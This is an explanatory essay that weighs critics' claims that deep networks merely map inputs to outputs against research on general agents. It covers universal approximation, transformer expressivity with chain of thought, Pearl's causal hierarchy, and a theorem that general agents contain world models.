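# Does deep learning only map inputs to outputs, and do general agents go beyond it?

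## What the claim says, and what is set against it

Deep learning makes computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To build a program that turns speech into text, engineers choose a neural network, which is a very general kind of program, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside it until its answers fit a large collection of recordings and transcripts. The method became practical on a large scale around 2012 and now underlies speech and image recognition, programs that play board and video games, and large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots. LLMs produce text by predicting the next word or word fragment.

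Critics of deep learning hold that its programs only map inputs to outputs, in a way that the training data fixed beforehand. Other researchers, many of them at the London laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), have tried to build general agents, which can pursue many goals in many environments, including some they were not trained in. Such an agent would have to work out strategies, which seems to go beyond mapping. Whether it does depends on what "mapping" rules out, and the critics disagree about that.

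### Networks, training and policies

A neural network is a formula full of adjustable numbers, called weights. The smallest possible network has a single weight, w, and computes output = w × input. Suppose w starts at 1, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 6. The network returns 2, which is too low. The usual training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which small change in w would reduce the error, makes that change and repeats, so w rises towards 3. When training ends, the weight is frozen at 3, so the input 5 always gives 15.

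Real networks have millions or billions of weights, arranged in layers. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, describes a typical network, one that reads handwritten digits. Its input units stand for the pixels of the image, its output units stand for the possible digits, and layers of hidden units lie in between, with a weight on each connection. During training, the network receives many images with their correct labels, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until a picture of a 2 tends to switch on the output for 2. Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, calls the resulting relation between inputs and outputs a mapping. The word just means a mathematical function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. The training distribution is the range of inputs from which the training examples came. If all the training images showed upright digits, an upside-down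 4 would lie outside it.

The digit reader uses supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns without being given right answers. It acts in an environment, occasionally receives a number that measures how well it is doing (the reward), and adjusts itself to collect more reward in the long run. DeepMind's best-known early example played Atari 2600 video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Silver, 2016) explains that the agent observed the pixels on the screen and the game score and chose a joystick direction. Its network, a deep Q-network (DQN), estimated the total reward to expect after each possible move.

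An agent's policy is the function it uses to choose its next action. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, a crude policy would be to move the paddle left whenever the ball is to its left. A strategy covers more than one step, such as hitting the same end of the wall repeatedly until the ball breaks through and bounces around behind it. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning defines a policy, roughly, as a mapping from perceived states of the environment to actions. So "mapping", the word critics use to describe the limits of deep learning, is already part of the ordinary definition of how an agent behaves.

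### The critics' claim

The best-known version comes from François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks. His post on the Keras blog, *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), describes deep learning geometrically. A network first turns its input, such as text or an image, into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Each layer then moves that point by a simple transformation, and together the layers form one complicated transformation from the input space to the output space. Gradient descent requires this transformation to be smooth, so that small changes in the weights have small, calculable effects. Chollet compares the process to uncrumpling a ball of paper one movement at a time. He concludes that a deep learning model is "just" a chain of continuous geometric transformations from one vector space into another.

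The post makes two further claims that can be judged separately from the geometry. The first is that most programs people might want cannot take this form, at least not at a practical size or in a way that training could find. Chollet's example was that no amount of data would train a network to read a product description and produce the code. Programs that write code from a description are now common products, so that example no longer supports the claim. The general question of which functions a network can express is mathematical and needs separate treatment.

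Chollet also claims that deep networks are capable only of local generalization, meaning that their mapping soon stops making sense as new inputs move away from the training data. People, he says, are capable of extreme generalization, which means they can adapt to situations they have never met with very little or no new data. In his example, a network learning to land a rocket on the moon would need thousands or millions of trial launches to sample the possible inputs densely, while engineers with a theory of physics would need one or a few.

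The third edition of Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, keeps this argument but puts more emphasis on networks being static. It now describes a network as a "parametric curve" fitted to data, a kind of database whose parameters are frozen after training. Chollet contrasts automatons with intelligent agents. An automaton, such as a thermostat, a list-sorting program or (in his account) an insect's brain, executes behaviour that something else put there in advance, and he places trained networks in the same class. An intelligent agent adapts on the fly. Chollet argues that to do this, it must be able to extract reusable abstractions from experience and recombine them on the spot into a model of a new situation. He grants that networks do a decent job of extracting abstractions during training, but says they have no ability at all to recombine them once training is over. Between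 local and extreme generalization he places broad generalization, which covers surprises within a single domain. A household robot that could enter any kitchen and make coffee would have it.

Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, raises a different objection in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017), which separates a function-based approach to artificial intelligence from a model-based one. The function-based approach fits a function to pairs of inputs and outputs, as physics students fit a line to their measurements. Others, most notably Judea Pearl, call this curve fitting, but Darwiche thinks the label underrates the rich structure of the functions in today's networks. The model-based approach represents knowledge about its subject and reasons with it.

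Darwiche illustrates this with a device in which air blown into a balloon raises a lever. From enough measurements of the amount of air, X, and the lever's position, Y, one can estimate a function Y = f(X) that predicts the lever's position well, which is enough for some purposes. But the function does not describe the mechanism, so it cannot be used to work out what happens if the balloon is pinched. His second example, taken from Pearl, is a traveller who can find a way round a blocked road with a map but not with only a list of left and right turns. No list of bounded size could cover every possible blockage.

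Of the three, Marcus concedes the most about what mappings can do. He writes that deep learning systems with infinite data could represent any finite deterministic mapping between inputs and outputs, and that with infinite computing power as well, there might be little need for anything else. But data is finite, so a network has to generalize, and he holds that it does so by interpolating between known examples and fails when it has to extrapolate beyond them.

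### Generality as the opposing aim

The opposing tradition defines intelligence by how widely an agent succeeds. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected informal definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Both later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind.

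In Legg and Hutter's formal version, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation o and a reward r, and the agent responds with an action a. Their exchange forms a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…. The agent is a function π that maps the history so far to a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a function μ that maps the history to a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The agent's success in one environment is its expected total reward there, and the environments are restricted so that this total never exceeds 1. To get a single score, they add up the agent's success over all environments that a computer could in principle simulate, giving simple environments more weight than complex ones.

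*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decision makers across a wide range of environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify that weighting. This objection applies to their numerical measure but not to their informal definition, which people still cite. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), for example, discusses it among other definitions.

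Legg and Hutter wanted to exclude skill at a single fixed task. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the IBM computer built for chess, would be useless until people reworked it. An earlier paper of theirs, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describes intelligence as the ability to deal with a range of possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate. Chollet holds a similar view. In his textbook, he says that a test of intelligence must use tasks the system's makers could not have foreseen (he built the ARC-AGI puzzles for this purpose), and he too gives the example of a game whose rules change slightly. He adds that the more experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to reach a given breadth of skill, the less intelligent it is. The two camps therefore have similar ideas of what intelligence would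 look like, but they differ over whether training networks on more and more tasks leads to it. Chollet says it does not. If engineers fix a task in advance, they can use data to produce skill at it, but in his view no collection of skills produced this way adds up to general intelligence.

DeepMind's stated aim was generality. In slides for a 2015 conference talk, Silver wrote that the laboratory sought a single agent able to solve any human-level task, and his 2016 article describes agents that learn successful strategies for themselves from rewards and punishments. The Atari work was the first major example. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) presents DQN as a "general purpose learning agent". DQN used the same network architecture and settings for every game and received only the pixels, the available actions and the score. It beat earlier machine learning methods in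 43 of 49 games and reached over 75% of a professional human player's level in more than half of the games.

Silver says that DeepMind trained a separate DQN agent for each game, and he counts 50 games. The learning procedure was the same every time, but each run produced a network for one game, so the network that played Breakout had no training in Boxing. "One learner for many tasks" was therefore true of the procedure, and the critics could also be right, because they were talking about the trained networks. The later and harder aim is a single trained system that handles many tasks, including held-out tasks, which are kept out of training and used only for testing.

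### Three readings of "only a mapping"

The claim that a deep network only maps inputs to outputs can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

1. A trained network computes one fixed function. The same weights and the same input always give the same output, or the same probabilities over outputs.
2. A trained network works only near its training distribution and fails on inputs or tasks that differ much from it.
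3. A trained network cannot acquire a new strategy after training.

Reading 1 is true, more or less by definition, of any network with frozen weights. It is equally true of an agent with frozen weights, since Legg and Hutter's agent is a function from histories to actions. Reading 1 alone therefore does not distinguish the critics' networks from general agents. Darwiche concedes that a function from sensory input to thoughts or actions can capture every behaviour, intelligent or not. He asks whether the function for a given ability is compact enough for a network to hold and whether there is enough data available to find it.

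A game in Legg and Hutter's paper shows how little reading 1 excludes. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. A correct guess wins the coins. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess 1, because one head comes up half the time and the other outcomes a quarter of the time each. But the coins may be biased, and then a good player notices and changes strategy. If each coin lands heads with probability p, two heads come up with probability p² and exactly one with probability 2p(1 − p), so 2 is the best guess when p is above 2/3. Similarly, 0 is the best guess when p is below 1/3. A player can therefore use a rule that takes the share of heads in all tosses so far and gives 2 if it is above 2/3, 0 if it is below 1/3, and 1 otherwise. If 32 of the first 40 coins land heads, the rule gives 2. The rule is one fixed function,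 but its behaviour adapts to the coins because its input is the whole history of tosses, which grows as the game goes on.

Language models are in the same position. A model with frozen weights can get better at a new task from examples placed in its input, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples make the input longer but don't change the function. Whether this counts against reading 3 depends on what "new" means. The critic can reply that in the coin game the rule contained all three strategies from the start, and the history merely selected one. Chollet makes the same argument about in-context learning. He says the model fetches one of the many small text-processing programs it memorized during training and applies it to the case at hand. To refute reading 3, then, an experiment has to show that a system changes its behaviour in response to experience and also make it unlikely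 that the weights already contained the strategy.

The classic illustration of Reading 2 is an experiment Marcus ran in 1997. He trained small networks to return the number they received, such as 12 for 12. The inputs and outputs were in binary, with one unit for each digit, and all the training examples were even. The networks then handled even numbers they had not seen, such as 6 and 14, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, a network returned 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit was off in every example, and training never taught the network to switch it on. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. The networks were very small by present standards, and the training data fit "copy every digit but the last, and make that one 0" just as well as "copy". Marcus's point is that people still settle on copying.

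One of the three readings can be true of a system while another is false, in every combination that matters here. The one-weight network above, with w frozen at 3, computes a fixed function, so reading 1 is true of it. If the task is to multiply by three, the network gives the right answer for 5 million even though its only training example was 2, so reading 2 is false. Reading 3 is true, because no sequence of inputs will get it to multiply by four. An agent that runs the coin rule adapts to any pair of coins, biased or fair, but can't handle dice, so reading 2 is true of it and reading 3 is false.

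### Where the critics draw the line

The critics sort the same systems differently because they have different readings in mind. For Marcus, the Atari agent is one more mapping, from pixels to joystick positions. Kumaran and Hassabis offer its tunnel through the wall in Breakout as an example of a surprisingly far-sighted strategy, but Marcus says the system has no concept of a wall or a tunnel and has learned what to do in particular, heavily practised situations. Chollet also counts reinforcement learning as mapping. In his rocket example, he says explicitly that the network would need a dense sample of launches whether it learned from labelled examples or from rewards.

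Others draw the line at supervised learning. In *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world* (Harris, 2015), Andrew Ng, who then led artificial intelligence research at the Chinese search company Baidu, called the mapping of X to Y "such a narrow form of learning" and said the technical term for it was supervised learning. He added that people learn in many other ways, for which the field had not yet found the right ideas. A Manning textbook chapter likewise describes supervised learning as mapping a static input to a static output and introduces reinforcement learning as a different paradigm. By this criterion the Atari agent goes beyond mapping, because nobody told it the correct joystick move for each screen. But the criterion concerns how the weights were learned. After training, the Atari network is as fixed as the digit reader, and someone given only the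 two sets of weights could not say that one was a mapping and the other was not.

Darwiche draws the line differently, by whether the system has a model of the mechanism behind the data, from which it could work out the effect of a change it has never seen. He reports a remark by the computer scientist Hector Geffner that functions may suit cases where the goals are fixed, which fits the difference between an agent for one game and an agent for many. The training method alone doesn't determine whether a system meets Darwiche's criterion. A network trained on labelled data would meet it if the network turned out to contain a usable model of its subject, even with its weights frozen.

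It is also unclear how much of a system the claim covers. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined two neural networks with a tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game move by move. Silver lists it among the achievements of deep reinforcement learning, but neither Darwiche nor Chollet takes its victory as evidence about what a neural network can do alone. Darwiche denies that AlphaGo is a neural network. He grants that a Go player can be regarded as a function from boards to moves, but AlphaGo's developers did not build it by fitting such a function to data, and he leaves open whether a competitive Go function could be small enough to learn. Chollet agrees that AlphaGo is a hybrid and credits most of its intelligence to the search, which programmers wrote by hand.

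In his textbook, Chollet applies the same distinction to recent systems. He grants that a recurrent network, which applies its transformation in a loop, is slightly less limited than one that applies it once. He also exempts systems that use what he calls test-time adaptation, which means that they keep adjusting some of their weights while working on a problem, or search through many candidate solutions or lines of reasoning before answering. He says these systems cope with novelty better than static models do. This exemption narrows his claim a good deal, to networks with frozen weights that answer without any search. Many of the systems that people use as agents do not fit that description, because they reason at length before they act and run inside a harness, the surrounding software that passes them observations, carries out their actions and controls what they can remember.

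## What mathematics says a fixed function can and cannot do

Chollet's claim that most useful programs cannot take the form of a deep network is partly mathematical. Mathematicians studied a version of this problem in the 1980s, asking which functions a network can represent with any choice of size and weights.

### Universal approximation

In 1988 and 1989, George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two co-authors proved the first universal approximation theorems. The best-known version concerns a network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a simple activation function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

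If the activation function is not a polynomial, networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function f on any closed and bounded region of inputs. For any error ε > 0, there is such a network g with |f(x) − g(x)| < ε everywhere in the region.

Squaring a number between 0 and 10 is an easy case. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer can only draw a line made of straight pieces, with at most one bend per hidden unit, so the way to imitate a curve is to use enough bends. Ten units are enough to get all the whole numbers right:

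g(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) + … + 2 ReLU(x − 9)

Between 0 and 1 only the first unit is active, and the line has slope 1. At 1 the second unit switches on and raises the slope to 3, so the line reaches 4 at x = 2, and so on up to 100 at x = 10. Between whole numbers the line runs slightly above the curve. At x = 2.5 it gives 6.5 instead of 6.25, and the error is never larger than this 0.25. With a hundred units and a bend every 0.1, the largest error falls to 0.0025.

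The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but it gives no method for finding them. In its basic form, it also doesn't give the number of units that a particular function needs. In Marcus's copying experiment, weights that copy odd numbers correctly existed for his networks, but training on even numbers did not produce them.

The theorem also doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen region. Past 10, the squaring network has no more bends and continues in a straight line with slope 19. It gives 290 for 20, where the answer is 400, and 1,810 for 100, where the answer is 10,000. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that networks trained by gradient descent behave this way too. Outside the range of the training data, the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly become linear along any direction away from the origin, so the network can match only functions that are almost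 linear there. The same experiments found that networks extrapolated linear functions well, which agrees with the one-weight network that still multiplied by three at 5 million. This is good mathematical support for reading 2, the claim that networks work only near their training distribution. However, it concerns a simple kind of network, and how far that network generalizes depends on whether the target function is almost linear outside the training range.

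### One pass through a transformer, and many

The squaring network takes a single number, but a program that reads text must handle inputs of any length with the same weights. Most language models do this with a transformer, which converts each token (a word or word fragment) into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, an operation called attention, and then processes the result. All positions do this at once. Engineers fix the number of layers when designing the network, so a text of ten thousand tokens goes through the same number of layers as a text of ten.

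*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what a transformer can compute under this restriction. The standard method compares the transformer with a circuit of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers of gates, whatever the input length n, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If a transformer stores its numbers with around log n bits of precision and answers after one pass, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. To prove this, researchers replace each operation in a transformer layer with a small circuit and join the circuits together. Attention needs majority gates because it averages over many positions. Since the transformer has a fixed number of layers, the combined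 circuit does too.

Many problems that people solve step by step seem to lie outside TC⁰. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps pairs of cups n times and asks where the ball is. With only two cups, the ball has changed places if the number of swaps is odd, and a shallow circuit can count the swaps. With five cups, nobody knows a shortcut of fixed depth, and most complexity theorists think there is none. The cup game is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a sequence and updates its state after each item. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists simulating automata among the tasks that are too hard for a transformer that answers immediately. It also lists deciding whether a path of one-way links leads from one point of a network to another.

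These limits rest on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that it is still an open question whether TC⁰ equals P, the class of all problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limits also concern inputs that can be arbitrarily long, so a transformer with enough layers could still follow the ball through twenty swaps.

The situation changes when the transformer can write before it answers. In a chain of thought, each token the network produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. In the cup game, the model would write down the ball's position after every swap, and each pass would have only one swap to deal with. Merrill and Sabharwal treat the transformer as a function f from a text to its next token. If fᵏ(x) stands for the text after k steps and the dot for joining two pieces of text, then

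f⁰(x) = x  and  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)).

The function f and its weights stay the same at every step. What the loop can compute depends on how many steps it is allowed to take. The table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
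| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to n | Any finite automaton, but no problem that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It moves along a tape one square at a time, reading and writing symbols. A transformer has no tape, so in the proofs it writes a log of the machine's moves and the symbols the machine wrote. To find out what is on the current square, the transformer uses attention to add up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's position. It then uses attention to find the most recent step at which the machine was on that square and read the symbol written there. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that without a chain of thought, inherently serial problems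 would need a number of layers proportional to their length.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a somewhat idealized transformer, in which attention averages only over the highest-scoring positions and the normalization between layers is slightly generalized. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that the softmax attention of real models is also enough to simulate any Turing machine, given unlimited steps. Real models have limited steps because they can take in only a large but finite amount of text. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. As with universal approximation, the proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

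In *The future of deep learning*, a companion to his 2017 post, Chollet conceded that a loop makes recurrent networks slightly less limited, calling them "a bit more than a mere geometric transformation". He still considered them extremely limited because each step was a smooth transformation and the network carried information between steps only as a point in a continuous space. The second reason does not apply to a transformer that writes out its reasoning, because it carries information forward as a growing text made of separate symbols. The companion post called for networks with access to loops, branches and long-term memory, and a chain of thought is a crude way to provide them.

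Reading 1, that a trained network computes one fixed function, remains true of the network inside the loop. But this puts little limit on what the whole system can compute, because a fixed function in a loop can carry out any computation if it has enough steps. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they run whatever program is on their tape, and one fixed transformer could simulate such a machine running a learning algorithm. So frozen weights do not by themselves prevent a network from acquiring a new strategy after training. Reading 3, which says that a network cannot do this, has to be a claim about the networks that training produces.

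### A fixed function that learns

A learning rule can be far simpler than a universal computer. Consider a slot machine with two arms, A and B, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. A player estimates each arm's chance of paying as the share of pulls that won, after giving the arm one imagined win and one imagined loss to start with:

estimate = (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2)

The player always pulls the arm with the higher estimate and chooses A in a tie. This rule is a fixed function of the history, like the rule for the coin game. Here are some of its values.

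| History so far | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | A |
| A lost | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |
| A won | 2/3 | 1/2 | A |
| A lost, B lost | 1/3 | 1/3 | A |
| A won, A lost, A lost | 2/5 | 1/2 | B |

On a machine where only A pays, the player always pulls A. On a machine where only B pays, the player pulls A once, loses, then switches to B and stays there. The function is the same on both machines, and only its input differs.

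One could also write this function as a table with an entry for every possible history. Each pull has four possible records (A won, A lost, B won, B lost), so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories of ten pulls and about a trillion of twenty. A table for this player could be smaller, because the rule determines which arm comes next and leaves only two possible outcomes per pull. That makes 1,024 histories of ten pulls, but still about 10³⁰ of a hundred. The rule needs only four running counts and a comparison. A network of practical size that plays well over long histories must therefore use some regularity that many histories share, rather than store a separate answer for each one, although that regularity may be cruder than this rule.

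The rule learns, but not very well. Suppose A pays 60% of the time and B 90%. The player leaves A only if A's losses ever outnumber its wins, and the chance of this is 0.4/0.6, or two in three. In the remaining third of cases, the player never tries B and so never finds out that it is better. In the coin game, the player saw every toss whatever the guess was, but here the player sees only the results of the arms it pulls, so a good strategy sometimes has to pull an arm just to learn about it. We need experiments on agents trained across many tasks to see whether training produces functions that do this.

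### Seeing and doing

Judea Pearl's objection to deep learning is about what the data contain, so it would hold even if a network could compute anything. After a talk in December 2017, someone asked him whether the effort that goes into preventing networks from fitting their data too closely makes deep learning more than glorified curve fitting. In his written follow-up, *NIPS 2017*, Pearl (2017) replied that such a system still optimizes some property of the observed data and makes no reference to the world outside the data.

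Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sets out the theory behind this answer by sorting questions into three levels. Questions of association are about what one observation suggests about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is likely to buy floss. Questions of intervention are about what would happen if someone did something, such as doubling the price. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. He places deep learning at the level of association, along with textbook curve fitting.

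In Pearl's notation, P(y | x) is the probability of y when we observe x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when we intervene to set x. *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018), a blog post that introduces these ideas to machine learning researchers, gives the example of an espresso machine with a pressure gauge. The gauge reading is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but pushing the needle up by hand doesn't change that pressure.

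An example with two variables shows why more data would not help. Suppose X and Y are each 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and are always equal. A fair coin might decide X, with Y copying X, or a fair coin might decide Y, with X copying Y. Under either mechanism, half the cases are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Now suppose someone sets X to 1, overriding whatever normally decides X and leaving everything else alone. If Y copies X, then Y is certain to be 1. If X copies Y, then Y still depends only on its coin, so the probability that it is 1 stays at 0.5. A network trained on a billion cases would predict Y from X perfectly under either mechanism, but it could not determine from those cases which of the two answers is right.

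*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example in which the mistake would be serious. Patients who take a drug have a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than those who do not. Yet only 25% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, compared with 40% if nobody did. The drug helps some patients and harms others, and doctors normally choose it for those who stand to benefit more. Of the untreated patients who survived, about 90% would have died if they had taken it.

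The same chapter contains a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem. A structural causal model is a list of mechanisms, one for each variable, that set its value from other variables and from chance. Such a model determines the answers to all questions at Pearl's three levels. The theorem states that for almost every model, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the level above. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from observation to intervention has no exceptions. Whatever the true model is, another model fits the same observations but gives different answers about some action. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also states this. Bareinboim and colleagues add that extra computing time or memory makes no difference, so a chain of thought, however long,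 cannot remove this limit by itself.

Bareinboim and colleagues also warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. Observations combined with assumptions about the mechanism can often answer questions about actions. If Z is known to be the only common cause of X and Y, for instance, and Y does not influence X, then

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

To apply the formula, one compares cases with the same value of Z, then averages the results over the values of Z according to how common they are. Every term on the right-hand side can come from observation, and Pearl says that deep learning excels at estimating such quantities. The assumption about Z has to come from a source other than these observations. Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, therefore recommends combining data fitting with man-made models of how the data arise. He allows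 that learning from raw data alone may be a valid description of evolution, but considers it a bad strategy for research, partly because evolution is so slow.

An obvious reply to Pearl is that some learning systems do act. *ML beyond Curve Fitting* calls his dismissal of the field an overstatement that ignores reinforcement learning, and Bareinboim and colleagues themselves list reinforcement learning under intervention. An agent that could set X in the two-variable example could soon tell which mechanism it faced. If it set X to 1 and saw Y = 0 even once, Y could not be copying X. If it saw Y = 1 ten times in a row, the other mechanism would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result. This gives some support to those who draw the line at supervised learning, because a reinforcement learner's data include the effects of its own actions. But those data cover only the actions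 it has tried, as with the slot-machine player who never pulled B. Pearl's complaint in 2018 was about new interventions. He wrote that no learning machine could predict the effect of a government ban on cigarettes unless it had seen such a ban before.

Language models are a harder case, since most of their training consists of predicting text that other people wrote. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system trained only passively could learn to experiment. Their simplest environment had five variables, A to E, whose causal connections changed every episode. An agent first had enough steps to set each variable once and watch the others, and then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. The researchers wrote an expert program that tested every variable in turn, worked out the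 connections and took the best action. They then trained a network only to predict the expert's actions, so the network never acted during training.

In all the training episodes, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E. The network now chose its own actions, and it achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched those of any of four simpler methods. Two of these methods relied on correlations and two on rules of thumb, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value. In a second version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to test only those five, even for combinations absent from training.

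The team also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict the next word. The model had to change objects and observe the results to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the rewarded property was always one of the same two, and the model then faced an episode that depended on the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

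None of this contradicts the causal hierarchy theorem. The network in the five-variable task learned a policy of experimenting, and its own experiments during the test supplied the information it needed to infer the new connections. Observation alone at test time was not enough. The training data were also richer than the plain observations in Pearl's argument, because they recorded an expert's interventions and the results. Lampinen and colleagues make the same point about text, arguing that the results of an experiment are still evidence from an intervention when someone reads about them instead of running the experiment. Much of the text used to train language models describes interventions and their results, from scientific papers to accounts of people fixing faulty programs.

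The result counts against reading 3. A network that had learned only by imitation discovered a causal link that was absent from its training and used it to reach a goal. A critic could fairly reply that the network got its method of discovery from the expert, and that the new link joined two familiar variables in a familiar kind of task. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their causal structures were small and free of loops, that few experiments were possible, and that active learning can be much more effective than passive learning. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) gives a reason to expect difficulty in larger systems. It constructs a family of cases in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, while the information needed to answer questions about interventions grows with the square of the problem's size. In such a case, a network could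 predict observations perfectly with almost none of the knowledge it would need to act. The situation is different for an agent that succeeds at many different goals, and a separate theorem concerns what such an agent must know about its environment.

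## A proof that general agents must encode a model of their environment

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that under certain conditions an agent that can reach many goals in an environment must have almost all the information about how the environment responds to its actions. If the agent does well enough at a wide enough range of long goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its first moves can work out the probability of every result of every action, to within a small error. A later version of the paper is titled *General agents contain world models*, which fits the result better because the proof shows that the agent contains this information, but not that it uses it.

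"World model" is a loose term. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and other predictive models. In the theorem, it means only a table of estimated probabilities for what each action does in each state.

### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P_ss′(a), or P for short. These probabilities never change, the agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. For example, if a robot in front of a door that sticks (s) pushes it (a) and gets into the next room (s′) 70% of the time, then P = 0.7.

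A sub-goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals in a fixed order, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For example, if a cleaning robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, it can choose between two sequences of three sub-goals, so the goal's depth is 3.

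The agent is a function that takes the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible agent. For every goal of depth up to n,

(agent's chance of success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (best possible chance of success).

If δ = 0.1 and no agent could achieve a certain goal more than 80% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem states that for n > 1, the choices of such an agent determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

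|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 at depth 51 and about 0.053 at depth 201. Depth matters more than the failure rate here, since even for a perfect agent (δ = 0) the bound at depth 51 is 0.1.

### Reading probabilities from choices

The proof gives the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose the robot has a green button and a red button (any two actions would do), and its goal is to do one of the following:

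- press green, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times;
- press red, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens. It can only keep going back and pushing, so its one real decision is which button to press. With P = 0.7, the chances are as follows.

| k | Green succeeds | Red succeeds | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
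| 5 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Red |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Green |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Green |

An observer who does not know P can start at k = 0 and raise k one step at a time. A perfect robot first presses green at k = 7, so the observer estimates P as 7/10. In general, the robot switches to green at the median number of successes, which always differs from the average by at most one.

A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would have to switch at the same point, because at k = 6 the green button's 35% is well below nine-tenths of the red button's 65%. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot could first press green at k = 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

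Each push takes two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result. The button adds one more, so N pushes need a depth of n = 2N + 1. Ten pushes, for example, need a depth of 21. Richens and colleagues show that the switch is at most √(NP(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) from the average number of successes, NP. Dividing by N and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem.

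This bound holds for every δ below 1, so it is loose for good agents. For small δ and large n, the paper also gives a tighter rate, in which the error is the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n. A perfect agent has δ = 0, so only the 1/n term remains. After 100 pushes, its switching point would give P to within 0.01, while the general bound allows an error of 0.05 when P = 0.5.

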